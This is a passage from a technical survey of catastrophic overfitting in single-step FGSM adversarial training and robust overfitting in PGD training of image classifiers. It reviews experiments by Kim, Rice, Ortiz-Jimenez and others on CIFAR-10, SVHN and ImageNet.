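A decision boundary separates the images to which a network gives one label from those to which it gives another. In a robust network, moving an image farther in the attack direction makes a mistake more likely. Kim and colleagues found that this stops being true after a collapse. The network classified some images correctly both without a perturbation and with the full FGSM perturbation, but got them wrong somewhere in between. They named this decision boundary distortion. If $S$ is the set of images that the network classifies correctly at both ends, the distortion is the share of $S$ that it misclassifies at some intermediate point:

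$$d = \frac{\big|\{x \in S :\; f(x + k\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)) \ne y \ \text{ for some } 0<k<1\}\big|}{|S|}$$

They checked 100 points along the line for each image. Distortion appeared when their network lost its accuracy under PGD-7, disappeared when the network regained it, and returned when the network lost it again. Two networks they trained with multi-step attacks never showed distortion. During the collapse, the average PGD-7 perturbation shrank while the squared length of the gradient rose to about 35 times its earlier level, so smaller changes were enough to fool the network.

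Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli measured the same effect by scaling the FGSM perturbation. Before the collapse, longer perturbations lowered accuracy more. Afterwards, accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the full length, or 1.6/255, and rose as the perturbation grew beyond that.

However, their batch-by-batch run suggests that this distortion does not start the collapse. While robustness was disappearing, FGSM perturbations of every length were about equally ineffective. Short perturbations began to fool the network again only in the roughly 400 batches that followed, as a new boundary formed between the clean image and the FGSM image. Kim and colleagues saw distortion rise as robustness fell, but their measure is more sensitive because they counted an image as distorted if any one of 100 points failed. The two runs also used different versions of FGSM.

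One-step DeepFool is a clearer counterexample. Training with it also collapses, but no new boundary appears along the attack direction, and longer perturbations remain more effective than shorter ones. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli attribute the collapse to the perturbations themselves shrinking. Distortion is therefore typical of a collapse under FGSM, but a model can lose robustness to strong attacks without it.

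### How training rewards the distortion

Training does not repair the distortion because the training data does not include the damaged region. In the invented example, plain FGSM trains only on the image at $t=8$. An update can lower the loss there by lowering it along the whole line, which is real robustness, or by bending the curve so that it comes down again before $t=8$. Both changes reduce the training loss, which does not include the peak at $t=3.5$.

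Kim and colleagues illustrated this with the loss around a photograph of a dog. After the network had trained on the FGSM image, it began to misclassify some images between the photograph and the FGSM image, and this interval widened as training went on. They attribute this to the fixed step length. When they shortened each image's perturbation to the first tested point at which the network failed, training did not collapse.

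In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2023) tracked images whose loss falls when the attack is applied, as in the example, which they call abnormal adversarial examples. In a random-start FGSM run at 16/255, a few existed before the collapse, and the loss around them was already more curved than around other images. In the epoch of the collapse, accuracy under PGD fell from its peak to nearly zero in 18 batches, and the number of abnormal examples rose 19-fold. That number peaked one epoch later at about 66 times its level before the collapse.

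Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which training on abnormal examples distorts the boundary, and the distorted boundary produces more of them. As evidence for the direction of the effect, they note that the network's outputs became unstable on the abnormal examples one epoch before they did on the others. Leaving the abnormal examples out of training delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so training on them speeds up a process that has another cause. Their remedy instead penalises the network for producing such examples.

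### Gradient masking after the collapse

In a collapsed network, the gradient at the clean image is often unusually large, but it misleads a one-step attack because it describes the loss only very close to the image. This is a different form of gradient masking from the one in which a very confident network's gradient becomes too small to use. An attack that recomputes the gradient after each small step can usually find the vulnerable region, which is why PGD-10 exposes most collapses.

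The masking can still weaken PGD. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, studied a single-step method called FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from an average of earlier perturbations. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, their collapsed ResNet-18 had the following accuracies:

| Attack | Accuracy of the final network |
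|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.03% |
| PGD-10 | 11.40% |
| PGD-20 | 6.75% |
| PGD-50 | 3.74% |
| AutoAttack | 0.08% |

Testing with PGD-10 alone would have made the network appear to keep some robustness. Testing with too few attack steps was even more misleading for Pan's collapsing network, which had 86% accuracy under PGD-3.

### Inducing collapse by changing the images

Most studies observe a collapse that would have happened anyway. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, produced one where it did not normally occur, by adding a pattern to each image that depends on its label:

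$$\tilde{x} = x + \beta\, v(y)$$

Each of the ten classes has its own pattern $v(y)$, a coarse arrangement of light and dark areas whose entries are all +1 or −1. Adding the pattern with strength $\beta$ therefore changes every pixel value by exactly $\beta$. An attack with a radius smaller than $\beta$ can weaken the pattern but cannot reverse it at any pixel.

They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on such images with FGSM at several radii. At 4/255 and 6/255, training on the original CIFAR-10 images does not collapse. With the patterns, the result depended on their strength:

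| Strength of the pattern | Result of FGSM training at 4/255 and 6/255 |
|---|---|
| Much smaller than the radius | About the same robustness as on the original images |
| Close to the radius | Collapse to 0% accuracy under PGD |
| Much larger than the radius | High robustness from the patterns alone |

The same intervention caused collapse on other datasets, including CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and in a larger network.

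Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested which information a network used by showing it images with the correct patterns, no patterns or patterns from other classes. They used a radius of 6/255 and a pattern strength of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network relied only on the patterns and did no better than guessing on the original images. A network trained with PGD combined the patterns with the content of the images. The FGSM network behaved like the PGD network until about epoch 8, when it collapsed and began to rely on the patterns alone.

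Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also tracked curvature, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, averaged over 100 training images. It rose steeply at first in both PGD and FGSM training, then soon levelled off with PGD but kept rising with FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. They suggest that the network needs a more non-linear function to combine the patterns with the image content, and that the extra curvature then makes FGSM ineffective. Without an effective attack, training no longer favours the harder features, and the network can achieve high accuracy using the easy ones.

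A control experiment supports this account. Before the patterns were added, the part of each image that lay along the pattern directions was removed, so that the two kinds of information no longer overlapped. No combination of radius and strength then led to a collapse, and curvature remained low. An easy pattern therefore has to interact with the rest of the image to cause a collapse.

The evidence is weaker for unmodified images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255, curvature similarly rises steeply in FGSM training and levels off in PGD training. Removing fine detail from the images also prevented collapse at that radius, raising accuracy under PGD from 0.0% to 47.0%, but it did not help at 16/255. Randomly chosen patterns could also induce collapse, so the cause is not one particular type of image feature.

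In the same work, on ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, FGSM training with added patterns produced networks that PGD could not break but AutoAttack could. The attack gap would have looked small with PGD as the stronger attack. On the other datasets, PGD and AutoAttack led to the same conclusion.

### Large weights and hidden triggers

The growing Laplace filter suggests that a few weights might be responsible in deep networks too. In *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a PreAct ResNet-18 with random-start FGSM at 16/255, made small random changes to the weights of one layer at a time, and measured how much the loss changed. Before the collapse, the early layers were less sensitive than the late ones. During the collapse they became sensitive first, and afterwards they were the most distorted. The largest singular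 values of their filters, which measure how strongly a filter can amplify a signal, nearly tripled.

Lin and colleagues (2024) then removed weights from layers 1 to 5 of a collapsed network. Removing small weights made almost no difference. Removing the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM from about 26% to about 4% and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Doing the same in layers 14 to 17 had less effect. They conclude that the early layers contain pseudo-robust shortcuts, which defend against single-step attacks without making the network robust.

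The drop under FGSM supports the first half of that claim, since large early weights helped the network resist FGSM. The recovery under PGD is much weaker evidence. A network that always gives the same label scores 10% under any attack on a test set with ten equally common classes, so a rise to 2.65% could mean only that the damaged network responds less to its input.

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which someone adds a trigger pattern to training images so that the network links it to a particular label. In their account, FGSM perturbations contain a weak trigger for each class, which the network learns to recognise through a separate pathway. This is consistent with collapsed networks' high accuracy on FGSM images.

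Their main test keeps a running average of the perturbations for each class and adds a term to the loss that pushes new perturbations away from it. At 16/255 this prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in two types of network. The final ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with random-start FGSM had 14.76% accuracy under AutoAttack with the added term and 0.00% without it. They also found that collapsed networks contain weights far from their layer's average. Penalising these outliers kept all three runs stable, while an ordinary penalty on the size of all weights did not.

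The outlier penalty also worked on a related problem, "unlearnable" data. Such data contains label-dependent perturbations, so a network learns those and performs badly on clean images. With perturbations of 4/255, the penalty raised clean accuracy from 17.50% to 86.71%, but at 8/255 accuracy reached only 46.57%. These results support the comparison for weak triggers.

Other measurements by Zhao and colleagues fit the theory less well. A trigger should look similar within a class and different between classes, but the perturbations of their collapsed networks overlapped almost completely between classes. Perturbations within a class were also less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training. They argue that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation, which is possible but makes the theory harder to test. Fine-tuning a collapsed network on clean images, a standard defence against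 backdoors, could restore stable training, but they report that collapse tends to recur.

### The mixed Hessian

*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, attributes the collapse to rapid growth of the mixed Hessian. This is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss taken once with respect to the image and once with respect to the weights. If $M$ is this matrix, a small weight update $\Delta\theta$ changes the gradient that FGSM uses by approximately

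$$\nabla_x L(\theta+\Delta\theta) - \nabla_x L(\theta) \approx M\,\Delta\theta$$

When $M$ is large, even a normal update can turn the attack direction sharply. This could explain why robustness disappears within a few batches. Curvature measured at fixed weights does not account for this sudden loss. The paper claims that a regulariser designed to keep the training dynamics stable prevents collapse and lets single-step training match or exceed multi-step training. As with the other penalties, the regulariser's success would not necessarily show that growth of the mixed Hessian is the original cause of collapse.

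### Interventions and correlations

An intervention changes the suspected cause and checks whether the collapse changes too. The accounts with an intervention behind them differ in how much it establishes:

| Suspected cause | What the researchers changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of linearity (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | Penalised low gradient alignment | No collapse in their tests up to 32/255 |
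| A single filter (Andriushchenko and Flammarion) | Set the filter to zero in a one-layer network | Alignment largely restored |
| Fixed step length (Kim and colleagues) | Shortened the perturbation for each image | No collapse at 8/255 |
| Abnormal examples (Lin and colleagues (2023)) | Left them out of training | Later collapse |
| Abnormal examples (Lin and colleagues (2023)) | Penalised them | No collapse |
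| Interaction between features (Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues) | Added label patterns, then removed the overlap with the images | Collapse with the overlap, none without it |
| Large early weights (Lin and colleagues (2024)) | Deleted the largest 10% after the collapse | Much lower accuracy under FGSM, 2.65% under PGD |
| Triggers (Zhao and colleagues) | Penalised class-wide perturbations or outlier weights | No collapse at 16/255 |
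| Mixed Hessian (*A Training-Dynamics View of Catastrophic Overfitting*) | Added a stabilising regulariser | No collapse, according to the paper |

The experiment with added patterns is the strongest of these because it both caused a collapse and removed it by changing only the images. Most of the others prevent collapse with a penalty, which may have several effects at once. For example, a penalty on outlier weights could also reduce curvature, and one on curvature could stop abnormal examples from appearing. The success of so many different penalties is easiest to explain if the accounts describe parts of the same process. In that case, the network becomes more curved as it learns to combine features, a few large weights may produce much of the curvature, and training on failed attacks then makes the curvature worse.

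Whether the alignment penalty works also depends on the training recipe. Zhao and colleagues applied it at 16/255, and all three of their runs collapsed, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion had reported stable training at that radius.

Several other findings are only correlational, including the order in which the layers become sensitive, the growth of the gradient, and the new boundary that Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli saw forming after robustness was lost. Pan's account of drifting weights is also correlational, since it compares networks from before and after the collapse. The timing of these changes makes them useful signs of a collapse, but each could be a consequence of FGSM's failure rather than its cause.

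## The slow decline in multi-step training

Training against a multi-step attack such as PGD-10 usually avoids the sudden collapse, but accuracy on attacked test images can still decline slowly. In ordinary image classification, researchers tend to train for as long as they can because accuracy on test images normally keeps improving even after the network fits its training images almost perfectly. Rice and colleagues tested whether this holds for adversarial training by running PGD training until it converged. Accuracy on attacked test images peaked long before the end and then fell, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising.

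### Peak and decline on CIFAR-10

Their main experiment repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues at a radius of 8/255. They trained a Wide ResNet with 28 layers and ten times the standard number of channels in each layer. Training used PGD-10 and their standard 200-epoch schedule, with the first learning-rate cut at epoch 100. Shortly after that cut, test accuracy under PGD-10 reached 56.8%. It averaged 48.6% over the last five epochs, so the network became less robust over most of the second half of training. Training and testing used the same attack, so this 8.2-point loss, unlike the loss in catastrophic overfitting, can't come from a switch to a stronger attack.

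Rice and colleagues published their training logs in a code repository, *robust overfitting* (2020). One log follows a smaller network, a PreAct ResNet-18, through 110 epochs with a single cut in the learning rate, from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 60:

| Measurement | Epoch 59, before the cut | Epoch 64, best checkpoint | Epoch 109, end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy under PGD-10 | 46.0% | 56.3% | 63.9% |
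| Test accuracy under PGD-10 | 47.2% | 52.6% | 48.1% |
| Clean test accuracy | 73.4% | 81.1% | 83.3% |
| Test loss under PGD-10 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.50 |

Robust test accuracy rose by 4.5 points in the first epoch after the cut and stayed between 51.6% and 52.6% for about twelve epochs. It then fell by an average of about 0.1 points per epoch. Accuracy typically moved up or down by about half a point from one epoch to the next, so a few epochs are not enough to reveal the decline.

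At the end of training, the network still classified slightly more attacked test images correctly than it had before the learning rate was cut, but its average loss on them was higher, probably because it had become more confident in its mistakes.

### Results on four datasets

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographs of digits on house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used a second kind of limit on the attack. The limit described so far, written $\ell_\infty$, applies to each colour value separately. An $\ell_2$ limit applies to the length of the whole perturbation:

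$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \le \varepsilon$$

Under an $\ell_2$ constraint, an attacker can make large changes to a few pixels or small changes to many. If the change is spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 128/255 allows about 2.3/255 per colour value.

The table gives test accuracy under PGD at the training radius. The clean and robust accuracies come from the same checkpoints.

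| Dataset and limit | Robust, best | Robust, final | Decline | Clean, best checkpoint | Clean, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| SVHN, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 | 92.8% | 93.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 | 86.1% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 | 88.7% | 89.0% |
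| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 | 52.7% | 54.1% |
| CIFAR-100, $\ell_2$ 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 | 62.5% | 60.1% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 | 63.0% | 49.5% |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ 3 | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 | 59.9% | 36.8% |

Rice and colleagues used a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 with the $\ell_\infty$ limit, and a PreAct ResNet-18 everywhere else. Their standard deviations measure variation across the last five epochs, not across repeated runs. Outside ImageNet they are all below half a point, so every decline in the table is much larger than the variation at the end of training.

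Rice and colleagues give the radius for their ImageNet run with the $\ell_2$ limit as 76/255 in their tables, 128/255 in the main text and 3 in the description of the set-up. The correct value is almost certainly 3. They started from a network that Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues had trained at radius 3 and released in *Robustness (Python Library)*. Its listed accuracy is 35.16% at radius 3 and 54.42% at radius 0.5, which is almost exactly 128/255. The 37.0% that Rice and colleagues report for their best checkpoint fits only the larger radius. Their attack also took seven steps of length 0.5, and one step of that length would overshoot a radius of 76/255, or about 0.3. An example in the robustness documentation's *Training and evaluating networks via command line* uses radius 3 with the same step length and number of steps.

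### The large losses on ImageNet

On ImageNet, robust overfitting lowered robust accuracy by 22.8 points with the $\ell_\infty$ limit and by 31.8 with the $\ell_2$ limit, far more than the few points lost on the smaller datasets. The $\ell_2$ network ended up with almost no robustness.

For these runs, Rice and colleagues continued training released networks instead of starting from scratch. Further training raised the $\ell_\infty$ network's robust accuracy from 33.6% to 37.3% at the best checkpoint, then gradually reduced it by more than half, without any further cut in the learning rate. The $\ell_2$ network's robustness hardly changed until they lowered the learning rate to 0.001, after which it fell.

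The exact size of the $\ell_\infty$ decline is uncertain. Robust accuracy varied widely over the last five epochs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points, and the best checkpoint was chosen for having the highest accuracy. Some of the 22.8-point decline could therefore reflect a checkpoint that scored high by chance. But the final average is still 19.1 points below the accuracy of the released network, which was not chosen as the peak of this run.

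### Clean accuracy during the decline

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, clean test accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 points higher at the end of training than at the most robust checkpoint, so the extra training would have looked harmless or slightly useful to anyone who measured only clean accuracy.

Rice and colleagues write that both clean and robust accuracy deteriorate on CIFAR-100, but their figures show this only for the $\ell_2$ limit, where clean accuracy fell by 2.4 points. With the $\ell_\infty$ limit, clean accuracy rose by 1.4 points.

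On ImageNet, clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered photographs) also fell, by 13.5 and 23.1 points. With the $\ell_\infty$ limit, it had a standard deviation of 14.3 points over the last five epochs. Unstable training may therefore explain part of the ImageNet losses, in addition to the process seen on CIFAR-10.

### The role of the learning rate

Because the CIFAR-10 decline began soon after the first cut in the learning rate, Rice and colleagues tried smoother schedules on a PreAct ResNet-18:

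| Schedule | Learning rate during training |
|---|---|
| Piecewise | 0.1, divided by ten at epochs 100 and 150 of 200 |
| Multiple decay | 0.1, lowered by 0.01 every 50 epochs for 500 epochs |
| Linear | 0.1 for 100 epochs, a straight line down to 0.01 over the next 50, then 0.01 for 50 |
| Cosine | A smooth curve from 0.1 to 0 over 200 epochs |
| Cyclic | Up from 0 to 0.2 over the first 80 epochs, then down to 0 by epoch 200 |

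None of the smoother learning rate schedules prevented robust overfitting. Their curves were smoother, but robust test accuracy still stopped improving and then declined, usually well before training had converged. They also all peaked lower than the piecewise schedule. Much of the piecewise schedule's peak seems to come from the sudden jump in accuracy after a sharp cut in the learning rate.

Under the cyclic schedule, unlike the others, robust accuracy improved and then stalled twice, once while the learning rate was rising and again while it was falling. The best checkpoint came near the end. Lengthening the cycle to 300 epochs lowered robust accuracy at both the best and the final checkpoint. This is a sign of robust overfitting, since extra training should not make a network worse.

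They also adjusted the piecewise schedule. These are the highest test accuracies under PGD-10 that each version reached:

| Change to the schedule | Values tried | Best robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Cut from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100 | 53.3% |
| Earlier cut | Epoch 60, 70, 80, 90 | 52.6%, 52.7%, 53.1%, 52.7% |
| Different starting rate | 0.06, 0.08, 0.3, 0.5 | 52.6%, 53.3%, 51.3%, 49.0% |
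| Different rate after the cut | 0.006, 0.008, 0.03, 0.05 | 54.0%, 53.9%, 52.2%, 50.7% |

A deeper cut to the learning rate gave a slightly higher peak in robust accuracy, and a shallow cut gave a clearly lower one. Many of the differences are below one point and come from single runs, so they are weak evidence about the ideal schedule. Robust accuracy declined after the peak in all of these versions, and most of the decline came soon after the cut.

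A cut in the learning rate commonly triggers the decline but is not necessary for it. On SVHN, robust test accuracy began to fall before the first cut, after only nine epochs with the $\ell_2$ limit. Rice and colleagues started SVHN training at a rate of 0.01, which CIFAR-10 training reaches only after its first cut. They suggest that the decline begins when the learning rate is below some threshold, and that SVHN training starts below it. This is plausible, but both SVHN runs started at 0.01, so the experiments do not separate the effect of the low rate from that of the dataset.

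### Wider networks

Larger networks can fit their training data more closely, but in ordinary training they do not always overfit more. As a network grows, its test error often falls, then rises, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. Researchers often cite this pattern to explain why very large networks work well.

Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets with width factors from 1 to 20. The width factor multiplies the number of channels in each layer. They found double descent in robust test error too. Beyond a width factor of 5, wider networks were more robust at the end of training, although they still misclassified many attacked training images.

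Greater width raised the whole curve without removing the decline:

| Width factor | Robust test accuracy, best | Robust test accuracy, final | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| 20 | 58.2% | 51.2% | 7.0 |

At every width, the final network was less robust on test images than the best checkpoint, even though it was more robust on training images. Larger networks and longer training both allow a closer fit to the training data, but only longer training reduced robustness on test images. Rice and colleagues therefore treat double descent and robust overfitting as separate phenomena that can occur together.

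### The TRADES result

The decline also affected comparisons between training methods. TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, trains a network on clean images and adds a penalty when its outputs change under attack. Its reported test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6% under a 20-step PGD attack. Researchers widely regarded this as a real improvement over PGD training.

The public TRADES code lowers the learning rate after 75 epochs and stops one epoch later. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES for 200 epochs with their standard schedule, its robust test accuracy fell to 49.4%. They then compared the best checkpoints of TRADES and PGD training using the same Wide ResNet:

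| Attack used for testing | TRADES, best checkpoint | PGD training, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| The TRADES attack, 20 steps | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Rice and colleagues' PGD-10 | 55.0% | 56.8% |

The two methods were also close at the end of training, at 49.4% for TRADES and 48.6% for PGD training. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage thus came from stopping near its peak. Rice and colleagues argue that the same is true of nearly all the improvements over PGD training published by then.

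They tested TRADES with its original schedule and with their own, on the Wide ResNet and the PreAct ResNet-18. Robust accuracy clearly declined in three of the four combinations. The exception was the smaller network with the original schedule, which ends after 100 epochs. They attribute the exception to the short schedule and the network's limited capacity.

Their TRADES run with the $\ell_2$ limit is weaker evidence, because TRADES has no published settings for this case and they used the attack settings from their PGD training. Robust accuracy fell from 46.4% to 41.8% and clean accuracy from 84.3% to 66.1%. PGD training reached 71.6% robust accuracy with the same limit, which suggests that these settings did not suit TRADES.

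### Smaller perturbation radii

The decline depends on how strong the attack is. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, compared PGD training on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255, 4/255, 6/255 and 8/255, and found that robust overfitting was relatively mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger radii. This is to be expected if the attack is responsible, because a radius of zero gives ordinary training, where such a decline is uncommon. In the 200-epoch run they examined most closely, the best checkpoint came at epoch 108.

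The radius may also help explain why the declines were smaller with the $\ell_2$ limit on SVHN and CIFAR. The networks were much more accurate under the $\ell_2$ attacks than under the $\ell_\infty$ ones, so the $\ell_2$ attacks were probably weaker.

### A gap without a decline

Robust overfitting is easy to confuse with a large robust generalization gap. The gap compares training and test images at one moment, whereas the decline compares two moments on the same test images:

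$$\text{decline} = A_{\text{test}}^{\text{best}}(S) - A_{\text{test}}^{\text{final}}(S)$$

Here $S$ is the attack, and the superscripts refer to the best and final checkpoints. The two quantities are linked by

$$\text{gap}^{\text{final}} - \text{gap}^{\text{best}} = \left[A_{\text{train}}^{\text{final}}(S) - A_{\text{train}}^{\text{best}}(S)\right] + \text{decline}$$

In the log of the PreAct ResNet-18, the gap between training and test accuracy grew from 3.7 points at epoch 64 to 15.8 points at epoch 109. Higher training accuracy accounted for about 7.6 points of this increase, and lower test accuracy for the other 4.5.

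Between epochs 59 and 64, the gap between robust training and test accuracy widened by 4.9 points, but this was harmless because robust test accuracy improved by 5.4 points. The gap was slightly negative at epoch 59, probably because the log averages training accuracy over an epoch, while the network is still improving, but measures test accuracy at the end.

A very large gap can also arise without any attack during training. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, studied 1-Lipschitz networks, which are designed so that the output never changes by more than the input does in $\ell_2$ distance. If an attacker moves an image by at most $\varepsilon$, the difference between any two class scores changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,\varepsilon$, so the prediction is provably robust if the correct class leads every other class by more than that amount. The share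 of images that meet this condition is the certified robust accuracy, which doesn't depend on the strength of any particular attack.

A convolutional network of this kind had a certified robust accuracy of 93% on CIFAR-10 training images and 62% on test images at a radius of 36/255. Prach and Lampert trained a simpler network without random changes to the images, such as cropping and flipping. Its certified accuracy was almost perfect on the training images, even at a radius of 1, but much lower on test images.

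They call this robust overfitting, but they measured a gap rather than a decline during training. In a separate experiment, they trained three types of model for increasing numbers of epochs. Clean and certified test accuracy improved with longer training and then levelled off. They compared separate runs of different lengths, not checkpoints from the same run, so accuracy could still have declined within a run. But the longer runs did no worse, whereas extending the cyclic schedule of Rice and colleagues from 200 to 300 epochs lowered robust accuracy.

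## Why test robustness falls while training robustness rises

Researchers have traced robust overfitting to the number of training images, to particular hard images, to the shape of the loss and to the way the attack changes during training. Some of these explanations show only why robust accuracy is higher on training images than on test images, not why it falls on test images as training continues.

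### Too few training images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 against PGD in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, two years before Rice and colleagues described the decline. The network fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but had only 47% accuracy on attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. Its clean test accuracy was about 87%, so most of the failure appeared only under attack. On MNIST, the same kind of training gave about 90% robust accuracy with a small gap.

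Schmidt and colleagues argued that CIFAR-10 may simply be too small for robust training, and they proved that such a shortage can exist in a simple model. An example has $d$ input values and one of two labels, and its values scatter around a centre that depends on the label:

$$y \in \{-1,+1\}, \qquad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta^*,\ \sigma^2 I)$$

The centre $\theta^*$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical entry has size about 1. The noise $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$, or about 7 for an image with 3,072 values. Each entry alone is therefore almost useless for guessing the label, but all of them together are very informative. With high probability, a single labelled example is enough to build a linear classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered data.

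Resisting an attack that can move every entry by $\varepsilon$ takes more examples. Over a wide range of radii, the required number $n$ lies between two bounds, where $c$ and $c'$ are constants:

$$c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\le\; n \;\le\; c'\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

Below the lower bound, no learning algorithm can do much better on attacked data than a classifier that always gives the same label, which is right half the time. The proof constructs the attack. After $n$ examples, the learner has an estimate $\bar z$ of the class centre. The attacker subtracts $\bar z$ from examples of the positive class and adds it to examples of the negative class, which makes the two classes look identical given what the learner knows. The attack is allowed if no entry of $\bar z$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. A typical entry has size $\sqrt{n/(\sigma^2+n)}$, and the largest of $d$ such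 entries is bigger by a factor of about $\sqrt{2\log d}$. When $n$ is much smaller than $\sigma^2$, the attack therefore works as long as

$$n \;\lesssim\; \frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{2\log d}$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is of order $\sqrt{d}$, this gives the lower bound.

The shortage depends on the type of data. In a second model, every input value is either −1 or +1, and rounding each attacked value to the nearer of the two undoes any attack with a radius below 1. One example is then enough even for robust classification. MNIST images are almost black and white, and adding a layer that rounds pixels this way greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed. On CIFAR-10 it made no significant difference.

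Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on increasingly large subsets of the training data. On SVHN, where they had more than 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

These results explain why a gap exists, but not why robust test accuracy falls during training. The bounds depend on the number of examples but not on training time, and the number of images is the same at epoch 64 as at epoch 109. The best checkpoint also shows that the 50,000 training images are enough to produce a more robust network than the final one. A shortage of data makes overfitting possible, but something else must happen during training to cause it.

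The same limitation applies to a bound from More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*. They consider a function trained with squared loss on labels that contain some unpredictable noise with variance $\nu^2$. Let $\hat R$ be its loss on clean training data, $\rho$ the perturbation radius and $K$ its Lipschitz constant, which is the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. Then

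$$\text{robust test loss} - \text{robust training loss} \;\ge\; \nu^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat R} + K\rho\right)^2$$

A training loss below the noise level means that the function has memorised some of the noise, which does not help on new data. Suppose that $\nu^2 = 0.25$ and $K\rho = 0.1$. With a training loss of 0.16 the bound is 0, and with a training loss of 0.01 it is 0.21. So the guaranteed gap grows as the fit improves, if the function does not become steeper. But networks do seem to become steeper during adversarial training, and a wider gap does not by itself mean that test robustness falls.

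### Hard images

In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) attribute the fall in test robustness to the network fitting the hardest training images late in training. They rank images by difficulty, measured as average loss under attack over all training epochs. The easiest CIFAR-10 images in each class look very similar, while the hardest are much more varied and include some that are ambiguous or mislabeled.

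They trained a ResNet-18 with PGD at 8/255 for 200 epochs on three subsets of 10,000 images, each with equal numbers from every class:

| Training images | Robust accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | No decline during training |
| 10,000 random | Declines, as with the full training set |
| 10,000 hardest | Training fails, with more severe overfitting |

Ordinary training on the hardest images still gave a useful classifier, so the harm comes from combining hard images with a strong attack.

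Liu and colleagues trained on all 50,000 images and tracked the loss on ten groups of images that differed in difficulty. At first, the loss fell fastest on the easiest group. Late in training, when the error on attacked test images rose, the loss fell fastest on the hardest groups.

They also estimated an upper bound on each network's Lipschitz constant, because a steep function is easier to attack. The table gives the bounds in units of 10,000:

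| Training images | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 | Radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 5.91 | 6.06 | 14.54 |
| 10,000 random | 28.98 | 79.96 | 93.63 |
| 10,000 hardest | 72.42 | 117.60 | 567.24 |

The upper bound for the hardest images was 12 times the bound for the easiest at a perturbation limit of 2/255, and 39 times at 8/255. Upper bounds can be far above the true value, so only the comparisons are very informative. The bound also rose during training on the easiest images, where test accuracy did not decline, so a network can become steeper without overfitting.

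A linear model shows why the radius matters. Liu and colleagues assume that the data comes from several sources, and that source $k$, which supplies a share $p_k$ of the data, has classes whose centres lie at a distance $r_k$ on either side of the origin. A small distance means hard examples. If the model trains only on examples from source $l$, its error on attacked test data is

$$\sum_k p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l) - \varepsilon\big)$$

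Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$, and $g$ increases with $r_l$, so training on easier examples gives a lower error. As an example with invented values, a test source with $r = 3$ might have $g = 0.9$ after easy training and $g = 0.6$ after hard training. Without an attack, the errors are 0.3% and 3.6%. With $\varepsilon = 1$, they are 4.5% and 21.2%, so the attack widens the difference from about 3 percentage points to about 17.

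The subset experiment directly changes the difficulty of the training images, but it also changes how varied they are. The easiest images resemble each other, so a network may fit them without memorising much. The evidence from the full training set is based only on timing. Hard images can also help. When Liu and colleagues added images to the training set from easiest to hardest, the result improved as long as training stopped early.

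### Images a network cannot learn robustly

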